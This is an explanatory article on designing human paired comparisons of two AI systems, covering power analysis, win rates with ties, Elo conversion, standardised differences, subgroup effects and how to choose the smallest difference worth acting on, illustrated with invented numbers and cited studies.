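# Power analysis and smallest meaningful differences in human comparisons of two AI systems

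## How a paired comparison by human raters works

In a paired comparison, human raters judge two AI systems by the answers both give to the same prompts. Developers of language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, run these experiments after changing how they train a model, to find out whether people prefer the result. The change is often a new alignment method, which is a way of training a model to behave as its developers and users intend, for instance to help with ordinary requests but withhold instructions for a crime. The existing system is the baseline, and the system trained with the new method is the candidate. Human raters are slow and expensive, but developers use them because most requests to an assistant have no answer key and, as Lee (2026) notes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, automatic metrics match perceived quality poorly on open-ended tasks.

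Power analysis relates the size of such an experiment to the size of the difference it can detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing. In each comparison, people scored a new model and its best competitor. In 69% of the comparisons they scored 100 items or fewer, and the usual number of ratings per item was three. Card and colleagues concluded that many such studies are too small to detect the modest improvements researchers typically hope to find.

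### From prompts to a verdict

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports a large comparison between a candidate trained to give as much help as it safely could and a baseline trained to refuse harmful requests outright. Their training was otherwise the same. Both systems answered 2,000 prompts drawn at random from real ChatGPT traffic, with a focus on requests related to illicit behaviour, and three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same design on a much smaller scale, in a human check on 60 scenarios drawn at random from a pool of 500. The random draw matters in both cases. If someone picks the prompts by hand, perhaps because the candidate already looked good on them, the result supports no conclusion about the requests users will send later.

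Each system usually answers each prompt once. A language model generates text partly at random, so raters see only one of the many answers the system could have given.

Before the raters see the answers, the experimenters remove the systems' names and randomize which answer comes first. Removing the names takes little effort and prevents labels from swaying the raters. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters slightly preferred AI-written text to human-written text when they saw no labels, but that the label "Human Generated" made a text more popular even when the label was false. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar bias with literary passages, among both human readers and AI judges. The AI judges picked the AI-written passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct ones. The labels in both studies contrasted a human with a machine,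 so the results don't show how many extra votes a candidate would gain from the label "new model".

The evidence on order is less clear. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare pairs of answers for an NVIDIA training dataset. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Perhaps the answer they had read last made the stronger impression, or perhaps stronger models had written more of the second answers. In either case, random order gives each system the favoured position about half the time, so a position effect adds some scatter to the results but doesn't systematically favour either system.

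The raters then make their judgments, each of which is one rater's verdict on the two systems' answers to one prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving every rater an equal share of the work, so that one fast worker's habits do not dominate the outcome. Designers disagree about how freely raters should be able to declare a tie. OpenAI's reviewers could do so freely on helpfulness, the annotators in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* were told to do so sparingly, and the NVIDIA team removed the option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. The share of ties therefore depends on the instructions as well as on how alike the two systems are.

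Finally, the experimenters use the judgments to estimate the difference between the systems and test whether chance alone could plausibly have produced it. OpenAI's reviewers found the candidate more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the baseline more helpful in 30%, which leaves about 17% for ties. Experimenters can turn such results into a win rate in more than one way, and the choice affects how large the difference looks.

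### Choosing and scoring

Raters can judge answers in two formats. In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In paired ratings, each answer gets its own score, say from 1 to 5, and the experimenters subtract one score from the other for each prompt. Some studies collect both. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, gathered 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 pairwise choices on the same 50 prompts, with 25 people judging every item.

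In the Wang and colleagues dataset, the same annotators first scored each answer and then chose between the two. Their choices closely followed the difference in helpfulness scores (a correlation of 0.90). But 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a winner after the annotators' choices were averaged. Two answers that both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale can still differ in ways a reader notices. Some of these pairs may also have had a winner because annotators had no tie option and had to favor one answer.

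Rating each answer separately can show that both systems failed. In a side-by-side choice, one answer wins even if both give dangerous instructions, and the data don't record that both were unsafe. OpenAI's reviewers therefore rated the safety of each answer separately, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and used side-by-side choice for helpfulness.

### Why both systems answer the same prompts

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses an exam analogy to explain why two models should be tested on the same questions. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second student may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out the second explanation.

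When raters score both systems on the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other removes any effect of the prompt's difficulty that is the same for both systems. In an invented example, the candidate scores 7 and the baseline 6 on an easy prompt, and they score 3 and 2 on a hard one. Both scores are four points lower on the hard prompt, but the candidate leads by one point each time. If an experimenter gave the easy prompt only to the baseline and the hard one only to the candidate, the candidate would score three points lower than the baseline.

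The general formula, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets it out for automatically scored tests, applies to any paired scores. Let $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the candidate's and the baseline's scores across prompts (how widely each set of scores spreads around its average), and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same prompt. With $n$ prompts, the variance of the average difference, which is the square of its typical chance error, is

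$$\frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_B}{n}.$$

With separate sets of prompts, the last term is zero. If the two systems' scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.5, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example with these values gives a reduction of one third, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The reduction comes only from factors that affect both systems' scores, chiefly the difficulty of the prompt. Pairing does not remove the random variation in how each system words its responses, or the variation from prompts that suit one system and not the other.

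Pairing also helps with differences between raters. If a lenient rater scores mostly the candidate's answers, the candidate looks better than it is. Riley and colleagues studied this in machine translation, where professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems. They strongly recommend that the same person evaluate every system's output for a given input. This removes the effect of a rater's general leniency, and of preferences that matter only on some inputs, such as strict views on style in one subject area. A side-by-side choice is paired by both prompt and rater, since one person compares two answers to the same prompt.

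### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has a deployed assistant, the baseline, and a candidate trained with a new alignment method. It draws 600 prompts at random from its users' requests, and each system answers every prompt once. Three different raters judge each pair of answers, for a total of 1,800 judgments. Thirty raters give 60 judgments each, and no rater sees the same prompt twice. The raters do not know which system wrote which answer, and the two answers appear in random order for each judgment.

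The raters declare a tie in 360 judgments (20%), which leaves 1,440 decisive judgments, in which one system wins. If the company wants paired ratings instead, it can keep the same layout and have each rater score both answers to each of their 60 prompts.

### What the test can get wrong

Suppose the candidate wins more of the 1,440 decisive judgments than it loses. The null hypothesis is that the systems do not differ, so each decisive judgment is equally likely to go either way. The company calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If that probability is below the significance level, usually 5%, researchers call the difference statistically significant.

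This procedure can produce two kinds of error. A type I error occurs when the company announces a difference between two systems that are equally good. The significance level is the accepted probability of this error. A type II error occurs when the candidate is better or worse but the test result is non-significant. Lee therefore stresses that a non-significant result is weak grounds for calling the systems equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

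Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a stated size exists. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. Because power depends on the size of the difference, the company's 1,800 judgments may have excellent power to detect a large difference and almost none to detect a tiny one.

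The standard error measures how far the study's estimate typically is from the true difference because of chance. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it. If the company repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the candidate averaged 2.57 for safety and the baseline 2.51 on a 0–3 scale, with standard errors of 0.008 and 0.009. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.012 and the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.08. Zero is well outside that interval, so the difference is statistically significant, but this doesn't show whether 0.06 of a point is large enough to matter. The team used Welch's t-test, which treats the ratings as two unrelated groups,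 even though each reviewer rated both answers. Testing the differences between each reviewer's two scores would have used the pairing.

### What would change on a second run

A standard error describes how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment, so its size depends on what a repetition would change. A repetition could use new prompts, new raters, or new answers from the same systems to the same 600 prompts, and each of these adds its own chance variation.

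Wang distinguishes between the variation in a model's score when it answers the same questions again and the variation when different questions are drawn. Only the first kind matters if the test is meant to measure performance on those exact questions, as in a driving test with a published question list. Usually the questions are a sample, so both kinds matter. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always answer the same way, either score could easily change by five on another 100 questions of the same kind, so the two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

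The same issue applies to raters. The company wants to know what people like its 30 raters would think, so variation due to which 30 it happened to hire counts as noise. Their personal tastes would be part of the answer only if the company wanted to know what these 30 people think. The results also apply only to the kind of people the study recruits. OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record on knowledge-worker tasks, and their verdicts may not match those of teenagers or security specialists.

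Training also involves chance, so running the same method twice gives two somewhat different systems. Card and colleagues distinguish comparing two trained models from comparing two training methods, which has to account for this variation. Alignment researchers often want to show that one training method is better than another. If they have trained only one system with each method, they cannot tell from human judgments alone whether the method was better or the training run was lucky, however many judgments they collect.

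For the invented example, the target is future prompts from the same users, future raters from the same pool, and fresh answers from the same two trained systems. It does not include other training runs. With this target, the 1,800 judgments give less information than 1,800 independent ones would, because three judgments come from each prompt and its pair of answers, and 60 come from each rater. How much less depends on the variance components, the parts of the variation that come from prompts, raters and everything else.

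Before hiring raters, the company has to decide how much better the candidate must be to make switching worthwhile. It also has to work out the smallest difference that 600 prompts and 1,800 judgments could reliably detect. If that difference is larger than the one that would justify switching, the study will often miss an improvement the company would have wanted to act on.

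## Measuring the size of a difference between two systems

An analyst could truthfully report OpenAI's helpfulness result (53% wins, 30% losses and about 17% ties) as a win rate of 53%, 61.5%, 64% or 70%, depending on how they treat ties. In the invented example, suppose the candidate wins 810 of the company's 1,800 judgments, loses 630 and ties 360.

### Wins, losses and ties

Let $W$, $L$ and $T$ be the numbers of wins, losses and ties for the candidate. The decisive win rate leaves the ties out:

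$$\frac{W}{W+L} = \frac{810}{1440} = 56.25\%.$$

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses this measure for its human check and reports the share of ties separately. Readers need that share to work out how often people preferred the candidate.

Another option is to count each tie as half a win for each system:

$$\frac{W+T/2}{W+L+T} = \frac{810+180}{1800} = 55\%.$$

*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, uses this formula. It also counts a comparison as a tie when the verdict depended on which output came first.

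The net win rate is the share of wins minus the share of losses, with ties kept in the denominator:

$$\frac{W-L}{W+L+T} = \frac{810-630}{1800} = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Teams that build search engines often use the net win rate under other names. In *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), annotators marked each answer from the new system as better than, the same as or worse than the baseline's, and the resulting "Net Gain" is the net win rate.

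The last two measures contain the same information. Half the net win rate plus 50% gives the win rate with ties as half, so a net win rate of 10 points always corresponds to 55%, however many ties there were. Converting to the decisive win rate $d$ also requires the share of ties $t$:

$$\text{net win rate} = (1-t)(2d-1).$$

In the example this is $0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.10$.

The preference margin is the win rate minus one half. Lee calculates it from decisive judgments only, which gives 6.25 points here, while counting each tie as half a win gives 5. In Lee's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, the 10th percentile of the margin across model pairs was 13.3 points without ties and 10.5 with ties counted as half a win.

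Some papers use "win rate" for two further quantities, and both are easy to misread. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares research agents by their benchmark scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side but keeps it in the denominator. Under that rule, the company's candidate has a win rate of only 45% even though it beats the baseline, which has 35%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts a tie as a success when an AI judge compares an AI system's work with a human expert's, and the same rule would give the candidate 65%. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to match an expert, but it is misleading in a comparison of two systems, because two equally good systems with 20% ties would each score 60%.

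### Odds and Elo points

The odds are wins divided by losses, $810/630 \approx 1.29$, so the candidate wins about nine decisive judgments for every seven it loses. Public leaderboards usually convert odds into Elo points, a scale from chess. As Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, set out the formula, a candidate with rating $R_C$ has an expected score against a baseline with rating $R_B$ of

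$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_C)/400}}.$$

Solving for the difference in ratings gives

$$R_C - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}.$$

The decisive win rate of 56.25% equals about 44 Elo points. If ties count as half a win, as they do in chess, the expected score is 55% and the difference is about 35 points. An Elo difference is therefore as ambiguous as a win rate, but leaderboards rarely print the tie rule next to the rating. The table below converts from the decisive win rate, and its last three columns show how the net win rate shrinks as ties become more common.

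| Decisive win rate | Preference margin (points) | Odds | Elo difference | Net win rate, no ties | Net win rate, 20% ties | Net win rate, 90% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2 | 1.08 | 14 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 5 | 1.22 | 35 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 56.25% | 6.25 | 1.29 | 44 | 12.5 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 10 | 1.50 | 70 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| 65% | 15 | 1.86 | 108 | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| 75% | 25 | 3.00 | 191 | 50 | 40 | 5 |

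Near a win rate of 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Elo points. The Elo difference per percentage point grows as the win rate moves away from 50%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 Elo points, and going from 90% to 95% adds 130.

The conversion works only for two systems compared with each other. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. The best system had a win rate of 70%, but its rating was only 72 points above the runner-up's. On the usual 400-point scale, that difference implies a win rate of about 60% against the runner-up. The 70% is higher because it covers all the system's opponents, including one that won only 19% of its comparisons.

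### When most judgments are ties

Suppose instead that the company's raters declare a tie in 90% of judgments and split the rest 60/40 in the candidate's favour. Of 1,800 judgments, 1,620 are ties, 108 are wins and 72 are losses. The decisive win rate is 60%, or 70 Elo points, which would be a respectable lead on a leaderboard. The net win rate is 2 percentage points. If each tie counts as half a win, the candidate's win rate is 51%, or about 7 Elo points.

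All of these figures are correct. A researcher who wants to know which system people favour when they notice a difference needs the decisive win rate. The company is deciding whether to replace its assistant, so it cares more about the net win rate, which means that two additional requests per hundred would get a preferred answer.

The net win rate also has a flaw, which is that it doesn't show how often a candidate loses. A candidate that wins 51% of judgments and loses 49%, with no ties, also has a net win rate of 2 points. Switching to it would give users an answer they like less on nearly half of requests, compared with 4% in the case with many ties. A company worried about annoying its users would treat these two candidates very differently. Publishing the percentages of wins, losses and ties avoids the problem, since readers can calculate every other measure from them.

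Medical statisticians have argued about the same choice. Some heart trials compare each treated patient with each untreated one and count who did better. Their "win ratio" is wins divided by losses, which is the odds with ties left out. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* objects that this exaggerates the benefit when ties are common. In a trial of a heart-valve repair, with about 37% wins, 25% losses and 38% ties, the ratio was 1.48. Counting half the ties as wins and half as losses lowered it to 1.28. The article therefore recommends the second figure, the "win odds", in most cases.

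Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, prefer to keep the win ratio and report the net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) beside it. In a trial of replacement heart valves, the win ratio was 1.87 and the net win rate was 26.8 percentage points. They consider the win odds uninformative. Reporting the win ratio and net win rate seems better for comparing AI systems too, because a reader can use them together to calculate the share of ties. The win odds can be calculated from the net win rate alone, so they add no information to it.

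A tie can also hide whether both systems did well or both did badly. In *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025), annotators used the label "same" for both cases. In a safety comparison, that label would group two careful answers with two dangerous ones. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, lets people mark both results as unacceptable. It stores that verdict under its own label and treats it as a tie only when calculating ratings. Anand and colleagues likewise gave their raters separate "both good" and "both bad" options. The extra option takes almost no extra effort and records the cases in which both systems failed.

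### How often raters declare ties

A tie rate of 90% is realistic for some criteria. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose one answer or a tie on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | Ties overall | Language with fewest ties | Language with most ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | Hindi, 85.5% | Urdu and French, 99.0% |
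| Truthfulness | 72.4% | Yoruba, 28.0% | Spanish, 98.8% |
| Relevance | 42.7% | French, 4.9% | Norwegian, 64.9% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | Hindi, 2.5% | French, 95.1% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | Hindi, 2.0% | Urdu, 33.5% |

The prompts explain much of the safety figure. They included questions about how polar bears stay warm and how to sew on a button, which give a model little opportunity to do harm. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to reject any pair in which a system refused to answer. A study of an alignment method would include sensitive requests and keep the refusals, so it should produce fewer safety ties, but these data don't show how many fewer.

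The gaps between languages are harder to interpret. The six languages other than English used translations of the same 20 instructions, so the topics can't explain why annotators declared naturalness ties in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French ones. The models may have been uniformly fluent in French but not in Hindi. But the project had only 15 annotators for all seven languages, so one or two people who habitually declared ties could shift a whole language's tie rate. A company that pools results from its markets into one net win rate risks mixing such habits with real differences in quality.

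Tie rates don't always vary this much. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, with tie rates of 14.4% for logic, 17.6% for rhetoric and 15.6% for dialectic. Ties affect how many judgments a study needs, and a pilot with the study's own prompts and instructions is a better guide to the tie rate than either dataset.

Studies disagree about whether a high tie rate is a sign that two systems are equally good. Lee's data give some evidence that it is. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs of models he analysed, but 21.1% among pairs with decisive margins of 10 points or less. Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion from three datasets in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the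 two models' ratings made almost no difference. When they stopped updating ratings after a draw, the ratings predicted later results 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the rating system.

The two analyses measured different things. Lee compared tie rates across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes per pair, and only 34 pairs qualified. Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes and used GPT-4.1 to label how difficult and subjective the queries were. Close pairs may tie more often, and the type of query may still matter more for any single vote. A company that fills its study with easy questions will get many ties and a small net win rate even if the candidate is much better on difficult ones.

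### Rating differences in points and in standard deviations

With paired ratings, the simplest measure is the mean rating difference. If $C_i$ and $B_i$ are the scores of the candidate and the baseline in judgment $i$, and there are $N$ judgments, it is

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-B_i).$$

Suppose the company's raters score both answers from 1 to 5. If the candidate averages 3.9 and the baseline 3.7, the mean difference is 0.2 points.

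An average in points can still be ambiguous. The candidate's lead in OpenAI's safety ratings was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 3. Six answers in a hundred could have been one point safer, or two in a hundred could have gone from fully unsafe to fully safe. Someone trying to prevent disasters would want to know which, and could find out from a table of how many answers received each score.

The standardised paired difference divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences, $s_D$:

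$$d_z = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}.$$

If the individual differences in the company's study have a standard deviation of 1.0, then $d_z = 0.2$. This measure has no units, so it is convenient for sample-size formulas and for comparing studies that used different scales. The conventional labels "small", "medium" and "large" refer to standardised effects of this general kind.

Because $s_D$ depends on the raters as well as the systems, the standardised difference can change even when neither system does. Suppose that, of the variance of 1.0, 0.64 comes from variation between prompts in how much better the candidate is, and 0.36 comes from inconsistency in the raters' scoring. The company then replaces the raters with more hurried ones, whose inconsistency has twice the standard deviation. Their part of the variance rises from 0.36 to 1.44, the total rises to 2.08, and $s_D$ becomes 1.44. If the extra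 errors favour neither system on average, the candidate still leads by an average of 0.2 points, but the standardised difference drops from 0.2 to 0.14.

The standardised difference can also grow for reasons unrelated to the systems. If the company averages the scores of its three original raters for each prompt before calculating $s_D$, and the raters' errors are independent, the variance falls to $0.64 + 0.36/3 = 0.76$ and $d_z$ rises to 0.23. To interpret a standardised effect, readers therefore need to know whether the paper used single judgments or averages.

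Raw units are usually better for making a decision. A product manager can discuss whether a fifth of a point, or ten more wins than losses per hundred requests, justifies higher running costs. That discussion is much harder when the difference is expressed as 0.2 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the difference depends on who did the rating.

Raw units have weaknesses too. Anand and colleagues note that separate ratings depend on how each rater uses the scale. Even with paired ratings, a rater who gives only 3s and 4s will report smaller differences than one who uses the whole range. Noise also affects win rates, although they look like raw units. If careful raters would choose the candidate in 60% of decisive judgments and a fifth of those judgments become coin flips, the win rate falls to 58% and the Elo difference falls from 70 to 56. So the company should compare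 win rates from two studies only if the raters and instructions were similar.

### What an average over prompts hides

All these measures average over prompts, and the average can have the opposite sign from the result on an important group of prompts. Suppose that 540 of the company's 600 prompts are ordinary requests and 60 concern sensitive matters such as self-harm or weapons. The candidate has a net win rate of +15 points on the ordinary prompts and −35 points on the sensitive ones. The overall figure is

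$$0.9 \times 15 - 0.1 \times 35 = 10 \text{ points},$$

the same as in the original example. An alignment team that saw only this number might release a system that had become worse at the very thing the new method was supposed to improve. With equal numbers of ordinary and sensitive prompts, the same two systems would have produced a net win rate of −10 points. A measured difference therefore describes two systems on a particular mix of prompts, and the company has to decide whether that mix should follow its traffic or give more weight to requests where a bad answer does more damage.

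Anand and colleagues found a milder version of this in their speech data. Across all their sentences, ElevenLabs v3 was 34 points ahead of Bulbul v3 Beta. Its lead was 47 points on sentences with numbers and formulas written out in words. When the text kept its digits and symbols, Bulbul was ahead by 4 points, well within the margin of error. Someone choosing a system to read out bank balances would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

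Averages over users can be just as misleading. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to compare answers to programming problems as four types of user would. In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B on the original prompts, the win rate was 3% for a beginner, 1% for an intermediate programmer, 8% for a researcher and 91% for an advanced programmer. The average, about 26%, is not close to the rate for any of the four. The judges were language models imitating users, so the results don't establish that real programmers disagree this strongly, but a single win rate could hide such a disagreement if it existed.

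To find such patterns, the company needs either several judgments per prompt or groups of prompts defined in advance. Lee estimated that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions. But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, which makes it impossible to tell an unusual prompt from an unusual voter. The company's three judgments per prompt are a slight improvement. Separate net win rates for ordinary and sensitive requests would be more informative, although the estimate for sensitive requests will be much less precise than the overall one because it rests on only 180 judgments.

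## Choosing the smallest difference that matters

The smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is the smallest true difference that would change a decision or matter to users. For the company in the invented example, it is the lowest net win rate that would justify replacing the assistant. This number depends on what the company and its users value, so no statistical formula can supply it. The company should set it before seeing any results. Otherwise, a manager who already likes the candidate can see a net win rate of 3 points and choose a threshold that it meets.

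### The threshold and three similar numbers

Three other numbers are easily confused with the SESOI. The expected effect is the researchers' best guess at the true difference. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The smallest significant estimate is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. The table gives invented values for the company's study. Its last two rows are too optimistic because they treat all 1,800 judgments as independent.

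| Quantity | What determines it | Net win rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SESOI | The value of an improvement and the cost of switching | 10 points (derived below) |
| Expected effect | Earlier results and knowledge of the method | 14 points |
| MDE at 80% power | The design and the significance level | About 6 points |
| Smallest significant estimate | The design and the significance level | About 4 points |

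Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest estimating the expected effect by thinking first about how the effect varies and then about its average. Suppose the company's engineers think the new method noticeably changes the answers to a quarter of prompts, and that raters will prefer the candidate on 68% of those and the baseline on 12%. On the other prompts, raters should favour neither system. The expected net win rate is then $0.25 \times (68-12) = 14$ points. Even if the candidate won on every changed prompt, the net win rate would be only 25 points, so an expected effect of 30 would be too large.

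In *Sample Size Justification*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens lists six considerations for judging which effects are of interest: the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), the expected effect, the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant, the width of the confidence interval, the design's power across a range of true effects, and the effects found in earlier studies in the field. He presents them as complementary, but only the SESOI is about which differences matter. The rest help researchers judge whether a study could find such a difference and whether one is likely to exist.

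This is worth doing because a small study that finds no difference may rule out only large ones. In his example for the confidence interval, two groups of 15 people do not differ at all, and the study can rule out only differences of more than about 0.7 standard deviations. Psychological effects of that size include people becoming aggressive when someone provokes them, which is obvious without a study. Similarly, a comparison of two equally good AI systems with 50 decisive judgments can typically rule out only decisive win rates above about 64% or below 36%.

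Lakens generally prefers to plan the sample around the SESOI instead of the expected effect, because the expectation may be wrong. If the company plans for 80% power at its expected 14 points and the true difference is 10, its power is only about 52%, so it would miss a worthwhile improvement nearly half the time.

### Consequences and costs

A net win rate of 2 points is one extra preferred answer in every 50, or 40,000 a month if the company's assistant handles 2 million requests a month. Whether that justifies a switch depends on what a preferred answer is worth and what the switch costs.

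Let $F$ be the one-off cost of switching, $N$ the number of requests the candidate will handle before something replaces it, $c$ the extra running cost per request, and $b$ the value of one more preferred answer. The switch breaks even at a net win rate of

$$v^* = \frac{F/N + c}{b}.$$

Suppose testing and release cost €70,000, and the company adds €20,000 for a 1% chance of an incident that would cost €2 million. The candidate will serve for a year, or 24 million requests. Its answers are longer and slower, which costs 0.625 cents per request in computing and lost patience. The company values each additional preferred answer at 10 cents. The threshold is then

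$$\frac{0.00375 + 0.00625}{0.10} = 0.10,$$

or 10 points.

The cost of training the candidate is left out because the company has already paid it. If the question were whether to adopt the method for all future models, the cost of each retraining would belong in $F$. Latency (the delay before the user gets an answer) needs its own entry because raters usually see finished answers, so the delay doesn't affect their ratings.

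This method's weakness is that the threshold depends on a rough estimate of $b$, the value of a preferred answer. The threshold is 20 points if a preferred answer is worth 5 cents, but only 5 points if it is worth 20 cents. The company could perhaps estimate $b$ from how often users ask a follow-up question or cancel a subscription. The formula also assumes that a loss harms the company as much as a win helps it. Even so, people who disagree about the threshold have to say which assumption they dispute. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (Riesthuis and Cribbie, 2025), a review of how psychologists set these thresholds, says a practical advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that researchers can do it by themselves.

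Under this formula, two companies with different traffic can reasonably choose different thresholds for the same pair of systems. Ten times the traffic cuts the one-off cost per request to a tenth, which lowers the threshold from 10 points to about 6.6.

### Differences that people notice

An anchor is a second, more meaningful judgment that helps researchers interpret a score. Psychologists might measure people's mood twice, ask whether they feel better or worse, and take the average change among those who report a slight improvement as the smallest difference that matters. Riesthuis and Cribbie, citing Anvari and Lakens (2021), consider this approach viable but laborious.

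A developer could anchor the smallest difference that matters in two ways. The first is to ask users, after some weeks with a new system, whether it is noticeably better, and to find the net win rate at which enough of them say yes. The second is to have raters label each preference as slight or clear. Suppose the candidate has 810 wins and 630 losses in 1,800 comparisons, and 200 of the wins and 110 of the losses are clear. Its net win rate is 10 points overall but $(200 - 110)/1800 = 0.05$, or 5 points, for clear preferences.

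Researchers who use anchors assume that a difference matters only if people notice it. This assumption is reasonable for tone and readability but poor for accuracy, because a user who believes a false answer does not notice the error. It is worse for safety, since most users never make a dangerous request.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) contains data that could serve as an anchor for paired ratings. Participants rated two AI answers on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Some read the answers and others heard them. When participants chose a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. When they declared a tie, the average gap was 3 to 4 points.

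A SESOI of 34 points would be too large for the average rating difference. That is the typical gap when people had a preference, and they also chose winners at smaller gaps. The average over prompts can also change little when some answers improve a lot. If one answer in ten improves by 34 points and the others stay the same, the average rises by 3.4 points, although users get a clearly better answer to a tenth of their requests. Listeners chose winners at smaller gaps than readers did, so a threshold for a chatbot may not suit a voice assistant.

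Researchers also borrow thresholds for how much an automatic score must change before people notice. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that people typically can't perceive translation gains below 2 points on chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference translation. In the paper's own human check, one annotator per language compared about 50 sentences. The Bengali annotator slightly preferred the baseline, even though the new method had raised the chrF++ score by 1.98 points. The Polish annotator preferred the new method for 35% of sentences and the baseline for 41%, which the paper describes as near parity. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those percentages runs from about −30 to +18 points, which is too wide to show that people see no difference.

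A same-model control is another way to study what raters perceive. The company enters its baseline twice, with two separately generated answers to each prompt, and doesn't tell the raters. The true net win rate is zero, so any preferences come from random differences between the answers, their position or the raters' inconsistency. If raters declare a winner in 70% of these pairs, a similar share of decisive judgments in the real comparison is no evidence that the systems differ.

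The control cannot show which differences matter. With 20% ties, its net win rate would fall within about 13 points of zero 95% of the time with 180 independent judgments, and within about 4 points with 1,800. A company that used this range as its smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) would lower its threshold from 13 points to 4 just by hiring more raters, even though its users' needs had not changed.

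The opposite control uses pairs with a difference that raters should notice. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), six volunteers compared pairs of messages in which the researcher had written one to be warmer than the other. They picked the warmer message in 23 of 42 decisive judgments, which is close to chance. Jisun therefore declined to interpret the same panel's failure to see a difference between two versions of a model. The raters may have been insensitive to warmth, or their idea of it may have differed from the researcher's. Either way, a threshold for warmth would be useless until raters could recognise the intended difference.

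### Results of earlier comparisons

Another option is to use results that other developers have reported. OpenAI's safe-completion training in 2025 had a net win rate of 23 points for helpfulness. ElevenLabs v3 led another speech system by 34 points in the Indian-language comparison from 2026, and the new translation method from the same year had net win rates of 0 points in Turkish and −6 in Polish. These results vary too widely to suggest one threshold, and the comparisons measured different things.

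Larger collections of comparisons give a better idea of which margins are common. In Chatbot Arena, Lee found a median preference margin of 32 points among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, which is a decisive win rate of about 82%. A quarter of the pairs had margins of 19 points or less. Margins were at most 10 points in 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in a dataset of generated code. Lee warns that pairs with clear differences attract more votes, so the well-sampled pairs are not typical.

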